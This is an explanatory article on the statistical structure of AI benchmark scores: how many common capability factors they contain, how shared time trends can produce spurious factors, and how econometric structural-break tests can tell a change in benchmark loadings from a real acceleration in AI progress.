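If extra factors are real, they should help predict scores that the analyst did not use to estimate them. Zhu removed one benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven, re-estimating the factors on each training sample. Zhu mainly compared predictions from the plain average of the eleven benchmarks with predictions from three factors extracted from them.

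The main targets were four "economic" benchmarks, which imitate paid professional work or multi-step tool use. With ridge regression (linear regression with a penalty on large coefficients), the plain average explained 77% of the variance in their scores and the three factors explained 81%. Using the factors instead of the average reduced the mean squared error by 0.037, with a 95% interval of 0.019 to 0.055. The reduction was clear for three of the four benchmarks individually. The average reduction on the other eight benchmarks was slightly larger, at 0.048.

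The structural test found one factor, but the predictive test found useful information beyond it. The results can differ because 96 rows can be enough to show a small but consistent improvement in prediction and still be too few to show an extra eigenvalue clearly. The predictive result also depends on the method. With two kinds of decision-tree model, the three factors increased the prediction error by 0.23 and 0.18, although these models predicted less well to begin with.

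The three factors roughly correspond to agentic work, academic knowledge and hard physics reasoning. After Zhu adjusted for release date, the physics factor correlated at 0.67 with the agentic factor and 0.72 with the knowledge factor. The factors look more like variations on a common ability than separate abilities.

### Counts from other data

Earlier studies also found strong common factors but disagreed on the number. As Zhu recounts, Burnell and colleagues (2023) found three factors in 27 tasks across 29 language models. Ilić and Gignac (2024) found an average correlation of 0.73 among twelve tests across 591 models, with a general factor that correlated at about 0.6 with parameter count. Ruan and colleagues (2024) used principal components to predict performance and didn't try to settle the number of abilities. Maimon and colleagues (2026) used looser rules for keeping factors and kept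 eight from 44 benchmarks and 60 models.

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* used parallel analysis and kept one factor, which accounts for 75% of the variance. This agrees with Zhu's result, but both studies used scores from the Artificial Analysis leaderboard, so they are not independent confirmations.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) found more factors, using 4,395 models from Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models. The 19 tasks came from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection that ranges from logic puzzles to detecting sarcasm. Parallel analysis kept five factors, and six after Kearns removed the effect of parameter count. Sample size may be one reason, because chance correlations are smaller with thousands of models, which lowers the thresholds and lets weaker factors pass.

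Kearns argues that the general factor is largely a proxy for model size. Removing the effect of size lowered the average correlation between tasks from 0.64 to 0.48, which supports part of this claim. Kearns also points out that the largest factor's share of common variance fell from 72% in a standard linear model to 41% in a model with a size term and log-odds scores. But a version with log-odds scores and no size term also gave 41%, so the drop cannot be attributed to the size term. In Zhu's data, switching to log-odds raised the first factor's share from 74.5% to 91.8%. Because the variance share depends so much on how scores are scaled, it is a fragile basis for deciding whether one factor is enough.

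*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) compared six possible structures for six benchmarks, using answers to individual questions from more than 4,000 models on the same leaderboard. It tested how well each structure predicted held-out answers, measured by the probability that a correct answer gets a higher prediction than an incorrect one, which is 0.5 for guessing. A single general factor reached 0.90. Adding a separate factor for each benchmark raised this to 0.95 and matched the observed correlations better. Letting the benchmark factors correlate with one another matched the observed correlations best, but prediction fell to 0.77, a sign of overfitting.

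They also warn that many leaderboard entries are fine-tuned, merged or compressed versions of a few base models. Treating them as independent makes the results look too precise and biases the factor structure towards the largest model families. This especially affects rankings at the top. When Hardy and colleagues re-ranked the models by the general factor, adjusting for such effects, the new ranking correlated at 0.86 with the original, but only one model from the original top 1% stayed there. A frontier series contains only top models, so a good overall fit does not guarantee that it contains the right ones. The effect may be smaller among the major developers' flagship models, which are not variants of a few shared bases.

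### Claudiness and specialisation by developer

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examined what remains in the data behind the ECI after the first component. The analysis kept benchmarks from 2023 onwards and models with at least eight scores. The first component captured about half of the variance, with positive weights on the benchmarks that mattered most. The second component was only borderline significant in a parallel analysis, and the remaining components looked like noise.

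The second component, Claudiness, had its largest positive weights on agentic benchmarks, such as The Agent Company (0.42) and OSUniverse (0.37). It had negative weights on the video benchmark VideoMME (−0.35) and the hardest tier of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath (−0.26). The five models with the highest values were all Claude models, and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI.

Epoch AI filled in missing scores from the five most similar models, which could have strengthened a developer pattern if those were often other models from the same developer. But the ECI-style fit in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* didn't need filled-in scores, and its residuals, the gaps between actual and predicted scores, show a similar pattern. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than its overall capability predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower. On GeoBench, which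 involves images, Gemini models scored higher than predicted and several Claude models scored lower. The paper treats this as weak evidence that Anthropic and Google DeepMind optimise for different things.

Even slight specialisation of this kind can disturb a break test. If the record passed from a Gemini model to a Claude model, scores would jump on SWE-bench Verified and drop on GeoBench relative to the factor, although neither benchmark had changed. To avoid mistaking this for a loading break, the analyst can check whether the shift also appears among successive models from one developer.

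### Factors that come from a shared trend

Benchmark scores can have a dominant first component even without a common ability. In Epoch AI's correlation matrix, the median rank correlation between benchmarks is 0.73, but Epoch AI cautions that a wide range of release dates raises such correlations. METR's time-horizon measure, for example, covers models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. Models released that far apart will rank in a similar order on almost any benchmark.

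Suppose twelve benchmarks measure unrelated skills, but scores on all of them rise with release date. Among models of the same age, the scores are uncorrelated. If release date contributes a variance of 4 to each score and the unrelated skills contribute 1, every pair of benchmarks will correlate at 4/5 = 0.8 across the full set of models. The first eigenvalue is then 1 + 11 × 0.8 = 9.8, or 82% of the variance, slightly more than in Zhu's data. Within a single generation, the first component would account for only about 8%, plus a little by chance. Parallel analysis can't detect the problem because its random tables contain no trend.

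Benchmarks can appear to share a factor even when they have no common trend. *Spurious Factor Analysis* (Onatski and Wang, 2021) shows that a few principal components can explain nearly all the variation in many series that wander over time without any common factor, such as independent random walks without drift. The standard information criteria also select these false factors. For a large number of long, equally volatile random walks, the first three components explain about 61%, 15% and 7% of the variance.

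This happens because each random walk tends to end up far from where it started, so any two of them are usually strongly correlated, positively or negatively. The first false factor is shaped like half a cosine wave, nearly flat at both ends and steepest in the middle. An analyst who tested it for a change in slope could find an acceleration followed by a slowdown, even though the series are unrelated. *Spurious Factors in Data with Local-to-Unit Roots* (2024) extends the result to series that are highly persistent but slowly return towards an average.

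AI capability factors are probably not entirely of this kind. If the benchmarks were independent random walks, about half would have negative loadings, whereas Zhu's benchmarks all correlate positively. But a common upward drift would also make the loadings positive, so we can't tell from the signs whether the benchmarks share anything beyond general progress.

Zhu's date adjustment partly addresses this problem. Parallel analysis still kept one factor after the adjustment, which would not happen if the twelve skills were unrelated apart from a straight-line trend. However, the size of the trend's contribution is very uncertain. The 95% interval for the change in the first factor's share runs from a rise of 5.3 points to a fall of 32.7. With only one row per base model, the fall was 24.1 points instead of 14.9. The adjustment also removes only a straight line, so a shared curve or change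 of pace would remain and could look like a common ability.

One stricter check is to count the factors among models released within a few months of one another, which largely removes the trend. But these models also differ less in capability, so noise makes up more of the variation and the correlations fall even if a common factor exists. The sample may also be tiny, like the four reasoning models in Krakauer's table.

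Alternatively, the analyst can use changes in scores from one model to the next in a series. A steady trend then becomes a constant and drops out, and independent random walks become independent steps, which don't create a false factor. A real factor should make unusually large gains occur together across benchmarks. However, each change contains the noise of two scores. Suppose the factor's steps have a variance of 1 and each score has a noise variance of 1. The changes on two benchmarks then correlate at only 1/(1 + 2) = 0.33, and the first component of twelve such benchmarks accounts for only 39% of the variance, even though the factor is real. Epoch AI's frontier series for reasoning models has 13 members, which gives at most 12 changes, very few for determining the number of factors.

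In *Spurious Factor Analysis* (2020), a blog post on Onatski and Wang's result, the economist Francis Diebold suggests that cointegration may separate real factors from false ones. Series are cointegrated if they wander individually but some weighted combination of them does not. If benchmarks A and B have loadings of 1.0 and 0.8 on one real factor, the factor cancels out of A − 1.25B, which should stay near a constant level provided the idiosyncratic components don't wander. However, Onatski and Wang show that the usual Dickey–Fuller test, applied to the residuals left after extracting a factor, often wrongly indicates that they don't wander. An analyst whose residuals seem not to wander has therefore not shown that the factor is real.

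### What a dominant factor allows a break test to conclude

If benchmarks have risen together, it is reasonable to summarise the rise in one series and test whether its slope changed. Zhu found that a plain average predicts 77% of the variance in held-out economic benchmarks, which supports this use regardless of what explains the shared movement.

What a break would mean depends on why performance on different tasks rises together, and Epoch AI describes two possibilities. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so a faster-rising factor should bring faster progress even on tasks that nobody has benchmarked. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and developers work on all of them because customers want models that can do everything. A break might then reflect a broader or better-funded training effort, with little benefit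 for tasks that the training didn't target. Epoch AI considers Claudiness slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic's focus on agentic coding did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

The choice of benchmarks also limits the conclusion. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, scores on visual pattern puzzles correlated at only 0.09 with average scores on eleven standard benchmarks, although the comparison covered at most ten models. A break in a factor built from standard benchmarks may therefore provide little evidence about an ability they barely measure.

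A high share of variance also does not show that the loadings stayed the same or that an acceleration was general. A break in the loadings can itself create an apparent extra factor. To see why an acceleration may not be general, suppose an index gives equal weight to twelve benchmarks, and four agentic ones suddenly gain 0.9 standard deviations while the other eight stay still. The index rises by 0.3, as it would if all twelve had gained 0.3. In the first case, the residuals average +0.6 on the agentic benchmarks and −0.3 on the rest. In the second, they average zero on both groups. An analyst who finds a break in the factor should compare these group averages before and after the date and, if they have moved apart, fit a second factor and test each factor for its own break.

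## How a change in loadings can look like faster progress

The factor affects a benchmark score only through the product λ_i F_t, so we cannot determine either the loading or the factor from the scores alone. As benchmarks A, B and C showed, comparing benchmarks does not help if all the loadings change in the same proportion. Koo, Wong and Zhong (2023), in *Disentangling Structural Breaks in High Dimensional Factor Models*, point out that doubling every loading produces exactly the same data as doubling the factor (the two are "observationally equivalent").

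Doubling the loadings is equivalent to doubling both the factor's steady growth and its shocks. If only the growth rate doubled and the shocks stayed the same size, the scores would scatter less around the steeper trend than they would with doubled loadings. This difference is weak evidence in practice, because the analyst has to assume that the shocks did not grow, and frontier series are short.

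### The effect of the scaling convention

Economists usually fix the factor's scale by setting its variance to one. Koo and colleagues show that, under this assumption, a real change in the factor's variance has to appear as a change in the loadings.

This matters for how economists interpret the Great Moderation. Breitung and Eickmeier (2009), in *Testing for structural breaks in dynamic factor models*, tested 132 monthly US series for a loading break in January 1984 and found one in 55% of them. Koo and colleagues later tested separately for changes in the loadings and in the factor variance. They found only a variance change in a one-factor model, but with two factors they also found loading breaks, mostly in price series. In the 2024 version of their paper, they estimate that the total variance of the factors fell by more than 60%.

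The ECI gives each benchmark one slope and one difficulty for the whole period. If newer models' scores became more responsive to capability on every benchmark, the fit would have to attribute this to a change in capability itself. The ECI can therefore mistake a change in the loadings for a change in the factor, whereas the economists' usual method can make the opposite mistake.

A proportional change in all loadings is easier to imagine for AI than for an economy, where Koo and colleagues consider it implausible. If developers began to train on exam-style questions in every subject, scores might rise more than before for the same gain in usefulness outside the benchmarks. The analyst could not detect this from the scores alone and would need outside evidence, such as results on real work that nobody trained the models for.

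### Splitting a loading change into two parts

Koo and colleagues split any change in the loadings into a part that follows the old pattern and a part that does not:

Λ2 = Λ1 Z + W

Λ1 contains the loadings before the break, and Λ2 contains the loadings after it. With one factor, Z is a single number that rescales the old loadings. With several factors, Z is a matrix that can also mix the factors or change how they correlate. W is a new pattern of response that is orthogonal to Λ1, meaning that if we multiply each benchmark's entry in W by its old loading, the products sum to zero.

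With one factor, Z is the products of each old loading and its corresponding new loading, summed and divided by the sum of the squared old loadings. W is the new loadings minus Z times the old ones.

Suppose mathematics, coding and vision benchmarks all start with a loading of 1, and the factor keeps rising at the same rate. The table shows three possible changes in the loadings, listed in the order mathematics, coding, vision.

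| New loadings | Z | W | Pace of the average score | Pace of the vision score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2, 2) | 6/3 = 2 | (0, 0, 0) | doubles | doubles |
| (2, 1, 0) | 3/3 = 1 | (1, 0, −1) | stays the same | drops to zero |
| (3, 2, 1) | 6/3 = 2 | (1, 0, −1) | doubles | stays the same |

An analyst who doesn't know about the break will keep using the old loadings, which here means taking the plain average of the three scores as the index. After the break, this average equals Z times the true factor, apart from noise. Z is therefore the apparent slope ratio, the index's rate of increase after the break divided by its rate before.

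With the loadings (2, 2, 2), nobody can tell from the scores whether the factor sped up or the benchmarks became more responsive. With (2, 1, 0), the index continues at its old pace, which hides that progress doubled its pace in mathematics and stopped in vision. With (3, 2, 1), the index doubles its pace although vision has not sped up. The headline "AI progress has doubled" would then be true of the average but would badly mislead someone who needed a forecast for vision.

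Koo and colleagues interpret Z as a change in the factor and W as a change in the loadings. They argue that a change in the factor has a common effect on all series, whereas loading changes are specific to each series and so should be unrelated to the old pattern of loadings. This approximation is reasonable for the 124 economic series in their 2024 application, but much less so for a handful of benchmarks. In the earlier example, the loadings are 1.0, 0.8 and 0.5, and only benchmark B's loading doubles, to 1.6. The formula gives Z = 2.53/1.89 ≈ 1.34 and W ≈ (−0.34, 0.53, −0.17). By this interpretation, the factor became 34% faster and benchmarks A and C became less responsive, when in fact only B changed. If twelve benchmarks had equal loadings and one loading doubled, Z would be 13/12, an apparent speed-up of 8%.

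### Why a loading break adds factors

We can always rewrite a model with a loading break as a model with constant loadings and, usually, more factors. For the change from (1, 1, 1) to (3, 2, 1), define two new factors:

- G_1 equals F before the break and 2F after it, with constant loadings (1, 1, 1).
- G_2 equals zero before the break and F after it, with constant loadings (1, 0, −1).

Before the break, mathematics, coding, and vision all get F. After it, mathematics gets 2F + F = 3F, coding gets 2F, and vision gets 2F − F = F, as in the original model. If an analyst ignores the break and extracts principal components from the whole period, the components will estimate these two factors instead of the original one.

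When the loadings change to (2, 2, 2), W is zero, so the second factor has no loadings and drops out. A change in Z only rescales the existing factor, and a new factor appears only when W is nonzero.

Breitung and Eickmeier showed that, in general, one break in the loadings of r factors makes the whole sample look as if it had 2r factors, and k breaks make it look as if it had (k + 1)r. They simulated data from a single factor and added the same amount to every loading halfway through. Because the original loadings differed, the change was not proportional. When the amount was large, Bai and Ng's information criterion tended to give an estimate of two factors.

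Breitung and Eickmeier found that the number of factors was also overestimated in real data. The criterion gave seven factors for the US series from 1960 to 2003, but four for the years before 1984 and six for the years from 1984 on. For 209 series from the euro area, it gave nine factors for 1987 to 2007. When they split that period at the Maastricht treaty and the creation of the European Central Bank, the three parts had three, four and five factors. They suggest that the US count did not double because some loadings may have stayed stable or shifted at other dates.

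*Detecting big structural breaks in large factor models* (Chen, Dolado and Gonzalo, 2014) uses this inflation in the number of factors to diagnose the type of break. If the whole period seems to have two factors but the periods before and after the break have only one each, the loadings probably changed. If all three have two factors, it is more likely that both factors are real and the relationship between them changed.

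For AI data, this comparison will often be inconclusive because the extra factor can be very small. Suppose the loadings change from (1, 1, 1) to (3, 2, 1) halfway through the data, there is no noise, and the factor varies around zero with the same variance in both halves. The first principal component of the unstandardised scores then accounts for 98% of their variance. If the loadings change to (2, 1, 0) instead, it accounts for 90%. An analyst could see a nearly perfect single factor and miss that vision had not sped up in the first case, or had stopped improving in the second.

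### How much this distorts the factor

Economists disagree about how serious the problem is. Stock and Watson showed in 2002 that principal components still recover the factors when the loadings drift slightly and independently. Bates and colleagues recount that in a 2009 study of US data from 1960 to 2007, Stock and Watson got better results from factors estimated on the whole period than from factors estimated on parts of it, despite clear evidence that many loadings had changed around 1984.

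The formula for Z helps explain this robustness. If all the old loadings equal 1, Z equals 1 plus the average change in the loadings. Suppose the loadings change independently, each by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.5. The standard deviation of Z is then 0.04 with 144 series and 0.14 with 12. Unrelated changes could create an apparent speed-up of 10 or 20% in an index of twelve benchmarks, but would be very unlikely to create a doubling. If all the loadings rise by 0.5 together, Z is 1.5 however many benchmarks the index contains.

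Bates and colleagues worked out how much loadings can change while principal components still recover the factors as the number of series and dates grows. Loadings can fluctuate temporarily and independently, even by large amounts. They can also drift as independent random walks, provided that the total drift becomes small relative to the loadings as the sample gets longer. A one-time break can shift loadings by a fixed amount in the same direction, but only in a number of series that grows no faster than √N, where N is the total number of series. If N rises from 100 to 10,000, the number of affected series can rise only tenfold, so their share must fall.

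These conditions describe what happens as datasets keep growing, so they do not provide a cut-off for a particular table. Bates and colleagues therefore ran simulations with instability based on 144 US series. In one simulation, 35 of 100 series had a break, but the estimated factors stayed close to the true ones and forecasts were only slightly worse. Forecasts remained good even when 70 of the 100 series had a break. The estimated number of factors was more sensitive to breaks.

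There are two reasons not to take much comfort from this when judging a claim about AI acceleration.

The original loadings in the simulation were random and centred on zero, so about half were negative. Shifting the loadings of many series by the same amount was nearly unrelated to the old pattern, so the change mostly went into W. But all the benchmarks in Zhu's table correlate positively, which suggests that their loadings are all positive. If every benchmark starts with a loading of 1 and 35% of the loadings rise to 2, Z is 1.35, and the index will seem to have accelerated by 35%.

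Bates and colleagues also measured how well the true factors explained the estimated ones over the whole period, but this measure is not very sensitive to a change of scale. Suppose the estimate equals the true factor in the first half of the data and 1.35 times the true factor in the second half. If the factor varies around zero with constant variance, the R² is still 0.98. If the estimate is twice the true factor in the second half, the R² is still 0.90, so an estimate can be good enough for forecasting and still give a badly wrong slope ratio.

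Chen and colleagues take a stricter view and separate small breaks from big ones. A small break changes each loading by an amount that shrinks in proportion to 1/√(NT), where T is the number of dates. With 100 series and 200 dates, that is 0.007 times a constant. In a big break, neither the size of the changes nor the share of series affected shrinks as the sample grows. In large samples, small breaks affect neither the estimated factors nor their number. With big breaks, the estimated factors no longer match the original ones, and the information criterion selects one extra factor for each original factor whose loadings had a big break.

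They also simulated forecasts from 100 series driven by two factors, with a break in the loadings halfway through the 200 dates. Forecasts using two estimated factors got much worse as the break grew, but extracting four factors or letting the forecasting equation change at the break avoided this problem.

The two groups' results conflict less than they first seem to. The big breaks that Chen and colleagues study affect more series than Bates and colleagues' theorem allows. Chen and colleagues also want to estimate the number of factors correctly, which is harder than forecasting well. Bates and colleagues conjecture that the factor estimates remain consistent under some breaks that Breitung and Eickmeier's test would detect. So a significant loading break does not by itself make an index useless.

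The warning from Chen and colleagues seems more relevant to AI data. The ECI imposes a single factor in advance, which leaves no room for W. Loading changes are also unlikely to be scattered randomly across benchmarks, because a new training method, such as the one behind reasoning models, could affect many mathematics and coding benchmarks at once.

### The zero point and the trend

Economists usually remove trends and averages from their series first, which makes loading breaks easier to interpret. Chen and colleagues also assume that the factors average zero. A higher loading then makes the swings around the average larger but doesn't change the average level.

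An AI capability factor keeps rising, so it may be far from zero when a loading changes. Suppose a benchmark has an intercept of zero and a loading of 1, the factor rises by one unit a year, and the loading doubles when the factor reaches 4. The score jumps from 4 to 8 with no change in capability, and then rises by two units a year.

But the factor's zero is arbitrary. If we subtract 4 from every value of the factor and raise the intercept to 4, the scores before the break stay the same. If the loading then doubles and the intercept stays at 4, the score is 4 both just before and just after the break. Doubling the loading while keeping the intercept fixed therefore produces a sudden jump on the original scale, but faster growth without a jump on the shifted scale.

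The simplest solution is to set the factor's zero point at the suspected break date and let both the intercept and the loading change. The change in the intercept is then the jump on that date, and the change in the loading affects only the pace afterwards. If all loadings rise by the same proportion and there is no jump, the change looks exactly like an acceleration.

In the ECI's logistic model, a benchmark's log-odds are α_b(C_m − D_b), so a steeper slope α_b raises the predicted scores of models whose capability C_m is above the benchmark's difficulty D_b and lowers the scores of those below it. Suppose two benchmarks have slopes of 1 and difficulties of 0 and 2, and a model has a capability of 1. Its predicted scores are 73% and 27%. If both slopes double while the difficulties stay fixed, the scores become 88% and 12%. A change in capability would move both scores in the same direction,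 so the analyst can tell this loading break from faster progress.

That protection disappears if the difficulties can change too. Suppose the slopes double and the difficulties move from 0 and 2 to 0.5 and 1.5. The model with a capability of 1 still gets 73% and 27%, so its scores don't jump. A later model with a capability of 2 gets log-odds of 3 and 1, or 95% and 73%. With the old slopes and difficulties, it would have needed a capability of 3 to get these scores. An analyst who assumes the benchmarks stayed the same will conclude that capability rose by two units, when it rose by one.

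## Testing whether the loadings have changed

Econometricians can test for a loading break in the individual series or in the estimated factors. A series whose loading changed responds differently to the factor after the break. Principal components estimation holds the loadings constant, so the change also appears in the estimated factors. Tests on individual series can suggest which loadings changed, while tests on the factors produce a single result for all the series together.

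### One series at a time

The null hypothesis of Breitung and Eickmeier's basic test is that a given series has the same loadings before and after a candidate date. If the analyst chooses the date in advance, the test has five steps:

1. Extract the factors from the whole table by principal components.
2. Regress the series on the estimated factors and keep the residuals.
3. Make a truncated copy of each factor, which is zero up to the candidate date and equal to the factor afterwards.
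4. Regress the residuals on the factors and their truncated copies.
5. Multiply the R² of this regression by the number of dates, T.

If the loadings are stable, the truncated copies explain almost nothing, so the R² is close to zero. Multiplying the R² by the number of dates gives a Lagrange multiplier (LM) statistic. Under the null hypothesis of stable loadings, this statistic approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with as many degrees of freedom as there are factors. With one factor, the 5% critical value is 3.84. An R² of 0.05 over 100 dates gives a statistic of 5, so the test rejects stability.

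Two other tests are closely related to this one. The Wald test regresses the series itself on the factors and their truncated copies, and checks whether the coefficients on the copies are zero. The likelihood-ratio test uses T × [ln S₀ − ln(S₁ + S₂)], where S₀ is the sum of squared errors with one set of loadings for the whole period, and S₁ and S₂ are the sums for the two parts, each with its own loadings. All three tests are equivalent in very large samples, but they can differ a lot in small ones.

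If the break date is unknown, the analyst takes the largest statistic over the candidate dates. Boldea and Hall describe the usual practice of leaving out the first and last 15% of the dates, because a break there would leave too few observations on one side. For a single loading, this search raises the 5% critical value from 3.84 to nearly 9, so the R² of 0.05 would no longer be enough to reject a constant loading.

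The test also has to allow for errors that persist. If a series is above its predicted value this month, it will often be above it next month too, and such a run can look like a new loading in the simple test. Breitung and Eickmeier predict each residual from its past values, remove the same pattern of persistence from the series and the factors, and then run the test. They simulated 100 series over 100 dates without a break, with each error equal to half the previous one plus new noise. The corrected test gave a false alarm for 5.1% of the series, compared with 14.1% for a more common approach that keeps the original regression and only adjusts its standard errors.

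A change in the amount of noise can also cause false alarms. To prevent this, the analyst can divide the data on each side of the date being tested by the standard deviation of the series' noise in that period.

Even with these corrections, the rejections don't reliably identify which series changed. Chen and colleagues point out that a big break distorts the estimated factor, so a series with a constant loading on the true factor can appear to have a changed loading on the estimated one. This happened to benchmarks A and C in the earlier example, where only B's loading had doubled.

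### Why a larger break can be harder to detect

Breitung and Eickmeier's test can be worse at detecting large breaks than small ones if the analyst uses an information criterion to choose the number of factors.

In their earlier simulation, Breitung and Eickmeier shifted all the loadings of a single factor. With 100 series, 200 dates and original loadings that averaged 1, Bai and Ng's criterion almost always selected one factor for a shift of 0.3, 1.74 factors on average for a shift of 0.5, and two for a shift of 1.0.

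An analyst who uses one factor will find the break, because a single constant loading cannot fit both periods. With a second factor in the regression (G₂ in the earlier example), the analyst will probably miss it, because the series' loadings are then constant and the truncated copies explain nothing further.

Chen and colleagues used simulations to measure how much power a joint version of Breitung and Eickmeier's test loses when it uses too many factors. They simulated two factors and shifted the loadings on one of them by 0.1. With 100 series and 100 dates, the test detected the break in every run when it used two factors, but in only 22% of runs when it used three. More data did not help. With 300 series and 300 dates, the test with three factors detected the break in just 10% of runs.

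Yamamoto and Tanaka showed that the power of the test can fall as a common break grows. They fix this by computing the statistic for each plausible number of original factors and using the largest resulting value.

Breitung and Eickmeier recommend choosing the number of factors separately for the periods before and after the break. Han and Inoue (2013), in *Tests for Parameter Instability in Dynamic Factor Models*, object that this requires knowing the break date and that the selection criterion may be less accurate on the shorter samples. An index that always has one factor, like the ECI, avoids the loss of power, but the break can still distort its factor estimate.

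### Combining the tests of all series

With many series, some individual tests will reject by chance. Breitung and Eickmeier therefore combine the individual statistics s_i into one:

LM* = (Σ s_i − rN) / √(2rN)

N is the number of series and r the number of factors. A chi-squared variable with r degrees of freedom has a mean of r and a variance of 2r, so the formula subtracts the total's expected value and divides by the total's standard deviation. If all the loadings are stable, the result approximately follows a standard normal distribution, and values above 1.645 reject stability at the 5% level.

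A joint test can detect changes in the loadings that are too small to detect in any single series. Suppose twelve series load on one factor and their individual test statistics average 2. Even if none exceeds the 5% critical value of 3.84, the combined statistic is (24 − 12)/√24 = 2.45, so the joint test rejects.

In a simulation with 200 series, only 50 dates, no break and no persistent errors, the joint LM test gave false alarms in 4.6% of runs. The rate was 7.3% for the likelihood-ratio version and 16.9% for the Wald version, which is why Breitung and Eickmeier prefer the LM test. The LM test had good power in larger samples. With 100 series and 200 dates, it detected a shift of 0.1 in the average loading in 62% of runs and 0.15 in 97%.

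Small errors in the individual statistics also add up in the joint test. When each simulated error kept half of its previous value, the joint test with no correction for this persistence gave a false alarm in 99.9% of runs. Adjusting the standard errors only reduced the rate to 97.7%, while removing the persistence before testing reduced it to 5.5%.

The joint test also assumes that the idiosyncratic components of different series are independent, which fails if, for example, two benchmarks share questions. The Bonferroni method is a cruder alternative that does not need independence. It tests each of the N series at a level of 5%/N and rejects joint stability if any of these tests rejects. With twelve series, one factor and a known break date, at least one statistic would have to exceed about 8.2. The method is poor at detecting many small changes, and it would miss the break in the example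 above if all twelve statistics were close to 2.

### A regression among the estimated factors

Chen and colleagues turn the extra factor into evidence. Their null hypothesis is that there is no big break in the loadings, and their test has two stages:

1. Choose the number of factors for the whole period with an information criterion, and extract them by principal components.
2. Regress the first estimated factor on the others, and test whether the coefficients change at a known date or at any date in a range.

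In the earlier example, the loadings of three series change from (1, 1, 1) to (3, 2, 1) halfway through the data. If there is no noise and the true factor F has mean zero and variance one throughout, principal components give two estimated factors, which we scale to a variance of one over the whole period. They equal 0.57F and −1.29F before the break, and 1.29F and 0.57F after it. The two are uncorrelated over the whole period, as principal components always are, but regressing the first on the second within each half gives an exact fit, with a slope of −0.44 before the break and 2.27 after it.

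The analyst estimates the coefficients separately before and after the date and computes a Wald statistic, which measures the difference between the two sets of estimates relative to its sampling error. If the date is known, the statistic follows a chi-squared distribution with r − 1 degrees of freedom under the null hypothesis. The number of coefficients depends only on the number of factors, so the test works the same way for 50 series or 500.

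However, the new test needs the extra factor. In the simulation where Breitung and Eickmeier's joint test had lost most of its power, the new test detected the break in 97% of runs with three factors but in only 5.6% with two, barely above its false-alarm rate. If the table yields only one estimated factor, the test cannot run because there is no other factor to regress it on.

Chen and colleagues recommend the Wald version over the LM version. In one difficult design with 50 series and 50 dates, the Wald test detected the break in 99% of runs and the LM test in 2%. The Wald version is less reliable when the date is unknown and the sample is short. In a simulation with three true factors, 100 series, slightly persistent errors and no break, it gave these false-alarm rates at a nominal level of 5%:

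| Number of dates | Three factors extracted | Four factors extracted |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 25.0% | 45.2% |
| 100 | 8.2% | 13.8% |
| 200 | 3.0% | 4.0% |

With 50 dates and a break date fixed in advance, the corresponding rates were only 3.8% and 6.3%. Most of the problem therefore came from searching for the break date in a short sample.

### Comparing variances and correlations

Han and Inoue also test the estimated factors, but they compare all the factors' variances and covariances instead of one set of regression coefficients. Their null hypothesis is that all loadings are constant. For each candidate date, the analyst averages the squares and products of the estimated factors before and after the date, takes the differences, and combines them into a Wald statistic that allows for persistence in the factors. If the break date is unknown, the test uses the largest statistic across the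 candidate dates.

In the example with loadings (1, 1, 1) and (3, 2, 1), the averages are:

| Period | First factor squared | Second factor squared | Product of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the break | 0.32 | 1.68 | −0.74 |
| After the break | 1.68 | 0.32 | 0.74 |
| Whole period | 1 | 1 | 0 |

With r factors, there are r(r + 1)/2 such averages, so two factors give three and five give fifteen. Unlike Breitung and Eickmeier's joint test, this one allows the idiosyncratic components to be weakly correlated across series.

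Han and Inoue's test can also run with a single factor. If all loadings double halfway through the sample, the number of factors stays the same, but the average square of the estimated factor rises from 0.4 to 1.6. The test can detect this change, and it can also detect a factor that disappears. A doubling of the factor itself would produce the same numbers, but Han and Inoue attribute the change to the loadings because they assume that the true factor's variance is constant.

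This test can have less power in small samples than Chen and colleagues' test, even though it uses more information. Chen and colleagues compared the two on data from one factor, with 50 or 100 series and dates, after adjusting both to the same false-alarm rate, and their own test had more power in every case. In larger samples, the two performed about equally well.

A likelihood-ratio test can use the same averages differently. For each period, the analyst puts them into a matrix S with the squares on the diagonal and the products off it. The statistic is

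T ln|S| − T₁ ln|S₁| − T₂ ln|S₂|

where the vertical bars denote the determinant, and the subscripts 1 and 2 refer to the T₁ dates before and the T₂ dates after the candidate date. In the example, the determinant is 1 for the whole period but zero for each half, because the two estimated factors move in exact proportion within each half. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so the statistic would be infinite. Noise keeps the determinants above zero. If both were 0.05, 100 dates would still give a statistic of about 300, compared with a critical value of 7.8 for a known date and independent, normally distributed factors. This makes the likelihood ratio very sensitive to breaks that add a factor. A proportional change in the loadings doesn't bring the determinants close to zero, so the advantage disappears there.

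The analyst can also test whether the residuals of different series move together more than they would by chance. If one factor with constant loadings is enough, these residuals should be nearly unrelated throughout. In the example, a one-factor fit would leave opposite movements in the residuals of the first and third series. The test does not need a single break date, so it can also detect gradual drift. However, a real second factor with constant loadings would also leave related residuals.

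### Several breaks

A test for a single break can miss a pair of breaks. Suppose the loadings double after a third of the period and return to their old values after two thirds. Both halves of the data then have the same average variance, so a test at the midpoint detects no change. A search over all dates does better, but the single date it estimates describes only part of the change.

Baltagi, Kao and Wang work with the estimated factors and allow several breaks. Chen and colleagues note that their second stage is an ordinary regression, so existing methods for several breaks also apply there. In the usual sequence, described by Boldea and Hall, the analyst first tests the hypothesis of no break against the alternative of one or more. If the test rejects, the next test compares one break with two, and so on until a test does not reject or the search reaches its limit, often five breaks.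 At least 15% of the dates must lie between neighbouring breaks, so in a table with 40 dates, a segment could have as few as six observations.

### Separating factor variance from loadings

None of the tests on the estimated factors can by itself distinguish a change in the loadings from a change in the factors. Chen and colleagues give the example of two factors whose correlation switches from positive to negative while all loadings stay constant. Their test still rejects in this case.

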